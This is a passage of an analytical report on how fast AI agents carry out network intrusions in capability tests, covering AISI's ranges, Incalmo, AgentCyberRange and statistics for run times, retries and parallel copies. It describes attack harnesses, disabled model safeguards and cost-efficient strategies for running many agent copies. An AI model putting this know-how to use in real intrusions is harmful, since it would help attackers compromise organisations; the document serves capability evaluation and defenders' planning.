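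An average run cost $23.16. The published cost per compromised account, $17.47, is the average of six per-run figures. Dividing the total cost by all eleven account takeovers gives $12.63 instead. Several runs took over the same accounts, so one could also divide by the five different accounts, which gives $27.79. All three costs per account are defensible, and readers can choose between them only because Happe and Cito published the results of every run.

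Three security experts reviewed the logs to judge which accounts the agent had really compromised, which leads it had missed and which commands made no sense. They did not attack the network themselves, so the study has no human time to compare with the agent's two hours. Happe and Cito compare the agent's cost of $11.58 an hour with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing firms charge. But a skilled tester might get much further in an hour than the agent did, and the study didn't measure that.

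Models from 2026 got much further on the same practice network. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) ran nine models in a harness called NeuroSploit, three times each, with an eight-hour limit and no human help. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the harness compromised all three domains in 134 minutes. The published average of 44.7 minutes per domain is that time divided by three, so it doesn't measure how long the first domain took.

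This agent started with a working login, so its 134 minutes can't be compared directly with the earlier two hours. The login probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since every run in the 2025 study also obtained at least one working account and still took over no domain. The harness may explain more of it. Its 22 specialist agents for Active Directory and seven prepared multi-stage routes cover the kinds of weakness that the practice network is known to contain. Dos Santos was also testing their own tool, and on this network, as in Cato's laboratory, an outsider can't tell general skill from familiarity with the environment.

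The models may also have been trained on public solutions to the network. Happe and Cito looked for signs of this in 2025, such as an agent using one of the network's well-known passwords before finding it, and saw none. The training data of later models may include more walk-throughs, and possibly the logs that Happe and Cito published.

### A layer between the plan and the commands

In *Incalmo*, a joint project of Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested language models with and without a harness, which makes its effect easier to see. They first let the models attack simulated networks by writing their own commands. In the best of these set-ups, 47% to 90% of what the models tried was irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. The models carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly.

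Incalmo has the model choose actions instead of writing commands. The five kinds of action are scanning a network, searching a machine for information, moving to another machine, gaining privileges, and copying data out. If the model decides to move to a particular server, a conventional program written in advance works out how, does it, and reports the result. Other programs record everything found so far and calculate which routes are open, so the model doesn't have to search pages of old output for a password.

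The team tested this on forty networks of 22 to 50 machines, with five attempts per network of up to 75 minutes each. Using Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks, compared with three when the same model wrote its own commands. When the team replaced the five broad actions with 19 narrower ready-made ones on ten of the networks, none of the ten models tested succeeded on any of them. Small models with the full Incalmo layer also did better than large models without it.

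"Succeeded" here means that Incalmo reached at least one valuable machine or data set in at least one of five attempts. On 28 networks, all five attempts reached one. Incalmo got everything of value on only nine networks, even when the five attempts are combined. The lenient standard is reasonable because one database may well be enough for extortion, but it does not describe how a typical attempt ends.

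One of the networks is modelled on the one breached in 2017 at Equifax, the American credit-reporting company. The real attackers entered through web servers with a known, unpatched flaw, found passwords stored as plain text, and used them to take data from 48 databases. In the run that Singer and colleagues describe in detail, the model first took over a web server that gave it no further access. It then found login details on a second one, reached the databases and sent the data out through a web server. Copying all 48 databases took 54 minutes.

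Across the networks, successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. A chart in the same study gives a wider range, 14 to 70 minutes, for attacks that took everything of value. Runs were limited to 75 minutes, so any attack that needed longer would have counted as a failure and been left out of the range. One run with a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, lost 35 minutes to bad planning because it infected the same 15 web servers twice.

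The networks had no active defender and contained only known weaknesses. In its summary of an earlier round on ten networks, Anthropic acknowledged that the team had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. The layer would need new tools to threaten real networks, so it would probably succeed less often on a network its designers had never considered.

Newer models can do some of the layer's work themselves. According to Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 stole all the personal data in the Equifax replica in two of five attempts, using only standard, publicly available tools. Claude Sonnet 3.5, released a little over a year earlier, failed all five. Without the layer, Sonnet 4.5 still made no progress on five of the nine networks tested.

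Dos Santos found that a harness still made a large difference with 2026 models. Inside NeuroSploit, the models covered 96% to 100% of the attack techniques that the practice network allows, compared with 21% to 54% for models working without it. Coverage measures thoroughness, which matters to penetration testers because they want to find every route. A criminal needs only one, so a model that misses half the techniques may still achieve the criminal's goal just as quickly.

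### Why success rates by phase do not multiply

Multiplying the success rates for individual tasks does not necessarily give the chance of a complete attack. For the larger Ransomware 3.0 model on the company server, three tasks fell short of 100%: picking out the sensitive files (90%), reading them (10%) and encrypting them (90%). The product of these rates is about 8%.

The real rate was almost certainly far higher, because encryption doesn't depend on the model having read the files. In the run that Raz and colleagues recorded second by second, the model refused to read any files. The prototype still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files, and the refusal's only effect was to make the ransom note less personal.

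Leaving out the reading task gives 90% times 90%, or 81%, but this still assumes that failures at the two remaining tasks are independent. If each rate comes from ten runs, one run failed at picking out files and one failed at encrypting them. If the same run failed at both, nine of the ten attacks passed both tasks. Otherwise, eight did. We would need a count of complete runs to tell which, because the table only gives a rate for each task.

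In general, the chance that two phases both succeed is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and the last term can differ greatly from B's overall success rate. Singer and colleagues came across a clear case when they replaced Incalmo's conventional programs with language models. When they replaced one program at a time, the attack could still succeed on all three networks they tried, depending on which one it was. When they replaced all five, it failed on all three. Each unreliable part had been relying on the others to work. Failures also hide later opportunities, because an agent that can't get into one machine never sees the weaknesses that are reachable only from there.

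Retries, by contrast, make a multi-step attack more likely to succeed. In Happe and Cito's study, 35.9% of the agent's commands were invalid. At that rate, an attack that needed ten valid commands in a row and allowed one try at each would succeed about 1% of the time. With three independent tries at each, it would succeed 62% of the time. Real retries aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands a tool tends to get it wrong again. The agent's calls to one password-cracking program failed 94% of the time, and it often got around this by switching to a different program. Error messages also helped when they explained the mistake clearly.

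Scores by phase show what went wrong better than a single pass-or-fail result does. For example, they show that the larger Ransomware 3.0 model was limited mainly by its refusals. But they are a poor basis for estimating how long an attack takes, because every retry uses time, and an agent that gets stuck goes back to discovery and repeats phases it had already finished. A phase that nearly always succeeds eventually can still take so many attempts that the run reaches its time limit first.

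## Repeated trials in simulated networks

One successful run shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests each model on the same simulated network several times, caps the tokens for each run and publishes the failures along with the successes. Its best-known networks are The Last Ones, which is small and weakly defended, and Zero Energy, which has much stronger protection. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University took a similar approach in AgentCyberRange, and anyone can download their networks and repeat the trials.

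These tests all simulate general network intrusions rather than ransomware attacks, so no agent has to encrypt files, destroy backups or write a ransom note. They include the middle stages of a ransomware attack, which are discovery, gaining privileges and lateral movement. Attackers have to do this work whether they want to extort, spy or sabotage, so the times measured are evidence about those stages, but not about a whole ransomware attack.

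| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | AgentCyberRange, internal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Initial access already gained | An attack machine connected to the network, with no login | The address of an entry machine |
| Goal | Data theft and control of the whole network | Administrator control of the research division's Windows machines | Control of as many machines as possible |
| Planted path | Yes | No | Yes |
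| Stages shared with ransomware | Discovery, privileges, lateral movement, data theft | Discovery, privileges, lateral movement | Discovery, privileges, lateral movement, keeping access |
| Runs per model | 5 or 10 at the full budget | 11 or 12 for the two successful models | 3 per setting |
| Published times | None | Fastest and median | Average of all attempts, including failures |

### The Last Ones and its 32 steps

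The Last Ones is an assumed-breach test, and its 32 steps follow a path its designers planted. Nobody is watching for the attacker, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

Scoring by steps makes it possible to compare models that all fail. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, reports a best run of 22 steps. On a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. A pass-or-fail score would have hidden this progress because all seven models would have scored zero.

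The steps vary in length, however. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which correspond to about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) that AISI estimated an expert would need for the whole attack. On average, the completed steps would take the expert about 16 minutes each and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each. Converting steps into minutes at a constant rate would therefore overstate how close this run came to finishing.

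Descriptions of the end of the attack also differ. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the 32 steps lead to a "full network takeover". UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* calls the same exercise a data extraction attack, which fits the earlier account of an agent that must steal from a protected database. One long attack could include both, but if the theft comes before the final step, measuring the time to the theft would give a shorter result than measuring the time to the takeover.

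### What a larger token budget buys

AISI's study of the seven models found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, and that progress had not levelled off at the top of the range. The relationship was log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of steps. If the 59% is the gain for Opus 4.6, its average progress follows approximately

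steps = 9.8 + 5.8 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10 million)

where 5.8 is 59% of 9.8. At 100 million tokens this gives 15.6 steps. AISI reported an average of 16 for the same model in April, so the assumption is probably right. On this line, the first 10 million tokens buy almost ten steps and the next 90 million buy about six. Doubling the budget at any point adds fewer than two.

Raising a token budget takes no technical skill, while building a good harness may take months of engineering. It also costs little. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, around $46 with GLM-5.2 and around $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Anyone can download the DeepSeek and GLM models. A criminal who can pay several hundred dollars for access to a company can afford any of these runs.

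More tokens alone would still have been a poor way to finish the attack. If the trend for Opus 4.6 continued, the model would need about 670 times the largest budget to average all 32 steps, at about $57,000 a run. The real figure could be higher or lower, since the last steps are longer and the model may fail at one hard step however often it tries. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. On the same trend, Opus 4.6 would have needed more than a billion tokens to average 22.

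A token cap can also make a capable model look incapable. Besides its ranges, AISI has shorter, self-contained security tasks, on which it normally allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so its earlier failures on that task were censored runs that needed more tokens.

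AISI keeps the low cap because without it, the newest models succeed so often that the tasks no longer distinguish between them. A constant cap also lets the institute compare this year's models with last year's. The institute acknowledges that the cap and its simple harness understate what a model could do with more resources. The capped scores are useful for measuring progress, but someone estimating what a determined attacker could achieve would want results from the largest feasible budget.

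For some models, the results at large token budgets come from fewer runs. AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten runs each of up to 100 million tokens. Several older models had 10 or 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only five that continued to 100 million. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had none beyond 10 million. A curve of average progress can therefore move after 10 million tokens because the set of runs being averaged has changed, as well as because the agents got further.

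### From 22 steps to the whole network

In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. The attempts varied widely around the average of 22 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven, which did not get past the difficult stretch, averaged about 18 of the 32 steps, only a little more than Opus 4.6.

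AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the range in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and some of the rise from three to six between versions may be luck. Still, AISI reasonably concludes from the newer version's results as a whole that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions with the same name. A timing result should therefore identify the exact version tested.

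Part of the evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models released up to February 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete the range either, but it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

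The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing The Last Ones in full by the time of the comparison with downloadable models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5, and the best downloadable models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on this range. A test that the best models nearly always finish can't show which of them is better, or how they would do against a stronger network. AISI had warned in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could successfully attack a well-defended system, and it began to build harder ranges.

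### Zero Energy, a network with no planted path

Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took five months. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim was to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a route through a network when nobody has deliberately built one in.

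Zero Energy has no planted path, so before the first success, AISI could not be sure that there was any route to find. Until then, a failed run could have meant that no route existed, whereas a failed run on The Last Ones has missed a route that certainly exists.

The company has separate systems of accounts and permissions for its offices, network management and research, so an attacker who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further protections, including a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and attack-detection software on the machines. The agent started on an attack machine connected to the network but had no login. AISI told it to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows systems and to prove this by recovering the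 stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password, but gave it no other guidance.

AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs come from Zorz and Constantin, who took them from the technical report.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
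| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra has eleven runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Excluding that run is fair because the agent neither succeeded nor ran out of budget. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. This is the run reported in headlines, but the median run took almost three times as long.

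All three cost figures work out at roughly $10 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have been cheaper than its predecessor mainly because it finished sooner. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI allows on The Last Ones. Earlier models could not finish The Last Ones within that budget, although it is an easier network with far weaker protection.

GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete The Last Ones but failed every attempt on Zero Energy. Following a chain of known weaknesses is evidently easier than finding a route that no one has laid out. According to the technical report, the successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.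 Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### What made Zero Energy easier than planned

The agents had a better starting position than AISI intended because a misconfigured router in the range let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach internal services, including the servers that control accounts, without first taking over an outward-facing machine. Ransomware attackers commonly gain initial access by taking over such a machine. The published times leave out this step, and AISI's figures don't show how many hours it would have added or whether every run would still have succeeded.

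The error arguably made the range more realistic, since real networks contain configuration mistakes and attackers look for them. AISI didn't plant this one, so the claim that the network had no deliberate route remains true. But all 23 successful runs took place on the same network with the same mistake. They are strong evidence that the models can reliably beat this network, but weaker evidence about how many other well-protected networks they could beat.

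Zorz reports several other conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI switched off a Windows feature that isolates stored passwords from the rest of the machine, because the feature did not work well on the simulated computers. The software updates dated from before September 2026. The machines ran automated protection, but the company had no security team or AI system to investigate an alert and shut the intruder out. Fifteen hours would have given such a team plenty of time to act.

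AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or block cyberattacks. This makes sense in a test of ability, since a refusal is weak evidence about what a model can do. But the times don't apply to an ordinary customer, who might get no help or lose hours rewording requests. They are more relevant to someone who has found a way around the safeguards or stolen the model. They may also indicate what downloadable models will do later, if those keep trailing the leading models by some months.

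Other limits of the test may have made the models look less capable than they are. The institute points out that a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve the results. The two models can therefore do at least this well on this network from this starting position, but not necessarily against other targets. A skilled operator might shorten the 15.4 hours, while a correctly configured router and an alert security team might lengthen them or prevent success altogether.

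GPT-6 Astra's success depends heavily on the target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, concludes that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, yet the model beat it in every completed run. The two findings are compatible if "hardened" covers different levels of protection, or if the router error gave the model an advantage it lacked in Irregular's tests. Irregular also found GPT-6 Astra hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% versus 51%), so the rise from no successes to eleven out of eleven on Zero Energy probably came from greater skill at finding a way through. Evasion would matter more on a network with people responding to alerts.

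### An open range with a two-hour limit

Outsiders can't rerun AISI's trials because the institute does not publish its ranges. Liu and colleagues released AgentCyberRange's networks, along with the software that starts each agent, records its work and checks its successes, so others can rerun its trials. But as with the Game of Active Directory, future models may train on published solutions.

The team tested six combinations of model and harness, three times each at every level of difficulty. A run on the internal networks ended after 500 steps or two hours, unless the agent treated the task as complete and stopped earlier. The figures below are for the hardest level, where the agent had no map or hints.

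| Model | Average success rate | Solved in at least one of three runs | Average time per attempt | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% | 85 min | 37 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 22.0% | 92 min | 40 million |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 19.5% | 90 min | 22 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 19.5% | 81 min | 20 million |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 19.5% | 111 min | 18 million |
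| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 12.2% | 104 min | 18 million |

Each success rate is the share of the takeovers possible in the networks that an agent achieved. An agent can therefore score well without controlling a whole network, and the rates aren't comparable with AISI's counts of complete attacks. Liu and colleagues also left out twelve attempts in which Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons, so its 15% rate is an estimate of how well it does when it doesn't refuse.

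The gap between the first two columns of results reflects how much the runs varied. In one attempt on the first network, GPT-5.5 tried to take over a vulnerable service with a ready-made tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own attack program and got in. If a team had published only one of these runs, readers' impression of the model would have depended heavily on which one.

The agents lost a lot of time on the 113 of 156 machines that play no part in any planned route, often continuing when an experienced tester would have moved on. They also sometimes did not make full use of access they had gained. In one failed attempt, an agent took over a server that held a company's internal wiki but did not search the wiki thoroughly for passwords, so it never found the next machine. Some of the networks restart certain machines at intervals, which forces an agent to arrange a way back in or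 repeat its work. All of this lengthens an attack in ways that a short planted path through a small network would not.

AgentCyberRange has a separate set of tasks for breaking into websites, which often comes before the internal attack. GPT-5.5 again did best, finding and exploiting 16.1% of the weaknesses in an average of 28 minutes per application. Adding these 28 minutes to the 85 would not give the length of a full attack, because no agent went from a website into one of the internal networks in a single timed run, and most attempts at both kinds of task failed.

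*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes another public collection of tests, which is broader and less focused on networks. It combines security puzzles, cyber ranges, knowledge questions, tests of handling private data, and contests in which agents attack their opponents while protecting their own services. The models of the time scored about 70% on the knowledge questions but only 20% to 40% in the contests. A good match between model and harness improved contest results by up to 2.6 times. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the gap between knowledge and contest scores is a reason not to infer attack speed from a model's answers to knowledge questions.

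### Why success rates and budgets come before times

AISI measures progress to help governments prepare, and governments first need to know whether a model can carry out an attack and how much that would cost. A success rate with a token budget measures both directly, whereas completion times exist only for successful runs. If AISI had timed Mythos Preview's first ten runs on The Last Ones, it would have had completion times for only three, because the other seven did not finish.

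An average over all attempts includes the failures, so it does not measure only how quickly an agent can complete an attack. In Liu and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the shortest average time, although GPT-5.5 had more than twice its success rate. An agent's average falls if it gives up after an hour and rises if it keeps trying until the two-hour limit, regardless of how quickly it can complete an attack.

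A token budget is also easier to keep constant than a time limit, since slow servers and tools don't use it up. Two laboratories that each allow 100 million tokens give the agent roughly the same opportunity, which may not be true if they each allow two hours. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 used about 440,000 tokens a minute and GLM-5.1 about 160,000, so a two-hour limit gave GPT-5.5 many more tokens to work with.

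At those two rates, 100 million tokens would take nearly four hours with GPT-5.5 and more than ten with GLM-5.1. Cost is an imperfect substitute for elapsed time too, because the price of the same number of tokens ranges from $1.19 to $85. Elapsed time is still the most useful measure for defenders, who need to know how soon they must react. AISI's Zero Energy results are unusually valuable because they include times, token use and costs for runs that nearly all reached the same goal.

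### Why a stronger model can take longer

GPT-5.5 gained control of a domain in 40 minutes in Cato's laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model, needed a median of 15.4 hours, about 23 times as long, to gain similar control in Zero Energy. These times don't show that the newer model is slower, because the tests differed. Cato's agent had a login, and the company reported its fastest success after improving the harness between scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had to do original research on a network designed to withstand it. There is no earlier time on Zero Energy to compare, since GPT-5.6 Sol never finished.

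The same effect can distort an average even within a single test. Suppose an older model completes an easy network in one hour and always fails on a hard one. A newer model completes the easy network in 20 minutes and the hard one in 15 hours. The newer model is better on both networks, but the average time of a successful attack rises from one hour to 7 hours and 40 minutes because the older model's average leaves out its failures on the hard network.

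Time limits produce a similar distortion. The fastest Zero Energy run lasted more than five hours, so all 23 successes would have counted as failures under either AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit or the 75-minute limit that Singer and colleagues used for Incalmo. Even a 24-hour limit would have cut off more than half of GPT-6 Astra's runs. Longer times may therefore start to appear in results simply because testers let better models work for longer.

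Testing whether models are getting faster requires comparing them on the same network, from the same starting point and with enough budget for both to finish. The runs of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra come close to meeting these conditions. Both models succeeded in every completed run, and the median time fell from 42.6 to 15.4 hours, a speed-up of about 2.8 times. Faster servers could explain part of this, but the cost also fell by a factor of about 2.6, which suggests that the speed-up came mostly from the newer model needing less work to break into the network.

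## Why the fastest successful run can mislead

GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to beat Zero Energy, but its fastest of twelve runs took five hours. Constantin put the five-hour figure in the headline, as did Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

An agent's time varies even when the test stays the same. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and one early choice can lead an agent to a way in or to hours of useless work. On the website tasks run by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found 31 different weaknesses over three attempts, but only 17 of them in more than one attempt. The fastest time in a set of runs therefore depends partly on luck, and more so as the number of runs grows.

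### A minimum falls as runs are added

The simplest model of varying times is the exponential distribution, in which an unfinished run is equally likely to succeed in the next minute however long it has already lasted. If the mean time is m, then

P(one run takes longer than t) = e^(−t/m)

where e is about 2.718. The fastest of n runs takes longer than t only if all n runs do. If the runs are independent, their chances multiply:

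P(fastest of n runs takes longer than t) = e^(−nt/m)

This is the first formula with m/n in place of m, so the expected fastest time is m/n. For an agent that averages ten hours, that is two hours in five runs and 30 minutes in twenty. If two teams test identical agents, and one reports its best of three runs while the other reports its best of thirty, their published times could differ by a factor of ten.

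More runs make the estimate of the median more precise, but don't push it down as they do the minimum. The range from worst to best run, which AISI shades around each model's average progress on The Last Ones, has the same weakness as the minimum, because it tends to be wider for a model with ten runs than for an equally consistent model with five.

No real attack can take almost no time, because tools need time to run and data needs time to copy. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, studied programs that make random choices and so take a different time on each run. If no run can finish before some minimum time x₀, the expected fastest of n runs is

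x₀ + (m − x₀)/n

which levels off at x₀. They used the spread of single-run times to predict the gain from running many copies of a search program at once. The predictions matched the real gains well up to 100 processors, and were about 20% off at up to 256.

The Zero Energy times fit this second formula better. Without a minimum time, a median of 15.4 hours would imply a mean of about 22 hours, and the fastest of twelve runs should have taken less than two hours, but it took 5 hours and 18 minutes. With a minimum time, the published median and fastest time imply that this minimum is about four hours and the mean is about 20 hours. On that rough fit, the expected fastest time would have been nine and a half hours from three runs and just over four hours from a hundred.

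Whatever the distribution of run times, a thirteenth run under the same conditions would have had a 1 in 13 chance of being faster than all of the first twelve. Readers can't calculate the equivalent chance for the 40-minute run at Cato because Mittelman and colleagues don't give the number of attempts in their post.

### Runs that stop before success

An average over successful runs leaves out the unsuccessful ones, which would probably have taken longer. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, an introduction for clinical researchers, covers the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method. The method works for any interval between a well-defined start and an event, so it can also be used to analyse attack times.

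Here are six invented runs.

| Run | Ended after | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 h | Success |
| B | 3 h | Success |
| C | 4 h | Server fault |
| D | 6 h | Success |
| E | 8 h | Token budget used up |
| F | 10 h | Time limit |

The three successful runs average 3 hours and 40 minutes. All six runs average 5 hours and 30 minutes, but that average counts C, E and F as if they had succeeded when they stopped.

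The Kaplan–Meier method looks at each time when a run succeeded. It takes the runs still going just before that time, finds the share of them that did not succeed then, and multiplies these shares together:

share still unfinished at time t = product of (1 − d/n) over all success times up to t

where n is the number of runs still going and d is the number that succeeded at that time.

| Time | Still going (n) | Succeeded (d) | 1 − d/n | Share still unfinished |
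|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 3 h | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 6 h | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 44% |

Run C counts as still going at two and three hours, then drops out of the calculation. By six hours, an estimated 56% of attacks have succeeded. Leaving out run C would give 60%, and counting it as a failure would give 50%. The estimated median is six hours, the first time at which fewer than half the attacks remain unfinished. There is no estimate of the mean because nobody knows how long runs E and F would have needed.

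Based on this result, a security team that takes six hours to respond would be too late for about 56% of such attacks. The team could not work this out from the fastest time of two hours or from the average time of the successful runs.

The method assumes that a stopped run had the same prospects as the runs that continued. This is reasonable for a server fault, such as the one that ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy. Leaving that run out hardly affects the published median of 42.6 hours if the fault came early, but makes the median slightly too low if the fault came after 60 hours, because the run was already slower than the median.

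The assumption is less likely to hold for a token budget. An agent stuck in a loop may use up its tokens sooner than one making progress. The stopped runs may then be the worse ones, which would make the estimate too optimistic. An agent that refuses the task or wrongly declares it complete would not have succeeded however long the test lasted, so its run should stay in the count of unfinished attacks until the end. The software built by Liu and colleagues separates these cases by recording why each run ended, for example a timeout, a failed login to the model or an exhausted step budget.

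If every run stops before succeeding, the estimated share of runs still unfinished stays at 100% up to the limit. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol, which never beat Zero Energy, might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### The cost of starting again

An attacker whose agent fails can start it again. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a method for comparing optimisation programs, give the expected time until the first success:

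mean successful time + ((1 − p)/p) × mean failed time

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The fraction (1 − p)/p is the expected number of failures before the first success. Call that number F. With probability 1 − p the first attempt fails, which adds one failure and returns the attacker to the start, so F = (1 − p) × (1 + F). Solving for F gives (1 − p)/p.

If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, taking two hours when it succeeds and giving up after five hours when it doesn't, it fails 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times on average before succeeding. The expected time to a success is therefore 2 + 2.33 × 5, or about 13.7 hours, whereas averaging only the successful runs would give two hours. Dividing the total time of all runs by the number of successes also gives 13.7 hours. Ten typical runs contain three successes (6 hours) and seven failures (35 hours), for a total of 41 hours, or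 about 13.7 hours per success.

Most attackers would finish sooner than the average of 13.7 hours, because a few very long sequences of attempts raise it. The agent has a 51% chance of succeeding by its second attempt, so the median time is seven hours. But about one time in six, its first five attempts fail and it needs at least 27 hours.

The result depends heavily on when failed runs are stopped, as Hansen and colleagues warn. If the tester stopped runs after three hours instead of five and the agent still succeeded just as often, the expected time would fall to nine hours even though the agent had not improved. If the tester stopped them after one hour, the agent would never succeed and the formula would give no answer. Hansen and colleagues add that when a limit exists only for the test and fewer than half the runs succeed within it, estimates near or beyond that limit tend to be too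 pessimistic. The formula assumes that an attacker whose run reaches the limit starts again from nothing, but a real attacker could let a promising run continue.

The formula also gives every attempt the same chance of success. That is plausible when testers reset the network between attempts. In a real company, a failed attempt might alert someone who locks the attacker out, or it might yield a password that makes the next attempt easier.

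### Running copies in parallel

Instead of waiting for one attempt to fail, an attacker can run several copies of the agent at once. The chance that at least one of k independent copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to the same invented agent. The attacker stops every copy as soon as one succeeds, and starts a new batch if they all fail. Agent-hours are the total running time of all the copies.

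| Copies at once | Chance that the first batch succeeds | Expected wall-clock time | Expected agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 13 h 40 min | 13.7 |
| 2 | 51% | 6 h 48 min | 13.6 |
| 5 | 83% | 3 h 1 min | 15.1 |
| 10 | 97% | 2 h 9 min | 21.5 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 2 h | 40.1 |

Running a second copy at the same time adds almost nothing to the expected cost, because both copies stop as soon as one succeeds. At roughly $10 an hour per copy, the rate on Zero Energy, ten copies would cost about $215, compared with $137 for one, and finish more than eleven hours sooner. Going from ten copies to twenty would nearly double the cost and save less than ten minutes, because no copy can succeed in under two hours. A wall-clock time therefore means little without the number of copies that were run.

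On a real network, each extra copy of an agent also raises the chance of detection. Liu and colleagues found that their agents repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs. If each copy independently had a 20% chance of alerting a defender, ten copies would have an 89% chance of producing at least one alert. That alert could end the attack for all ten, since they share a network. Test runs usually don't have this problem. Liu and colleagues gave every attempt its own copy of the network, so mistakes in one attempt couldn't affect another.

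### How much ten or twelve runs can show

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in twelve runs out of twelve on Zero Energy, but an agent with a true success rate below 100% could also do that with some luck. To find how low the rate could plausibly be, set the chance of twelve straight successes at 5%:

p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore about 78%. By the same calculation, an agent that fails all five of its runs could still have a success rate of up to 45%.

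Claude Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones, three successes in ten, gives an exact 95% interval of roughly 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, as would three or fewer if it were 65%. This uncertainty carries over to the restart formula. If the invented agent's 30% came from ten runs, its expected time of 13.7 hours could be anywhere from under 5 hours to about 72, even if the two-hour and five-hour figures were exactly right.

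The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times in ten, and the older version succeeded three times. If the two versions were equally good, and had nine successes in total, a gap at least this wide would appear about 37% of the time. Hansen and colleagues point out that even four successes in fifteen against none in fifteen is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

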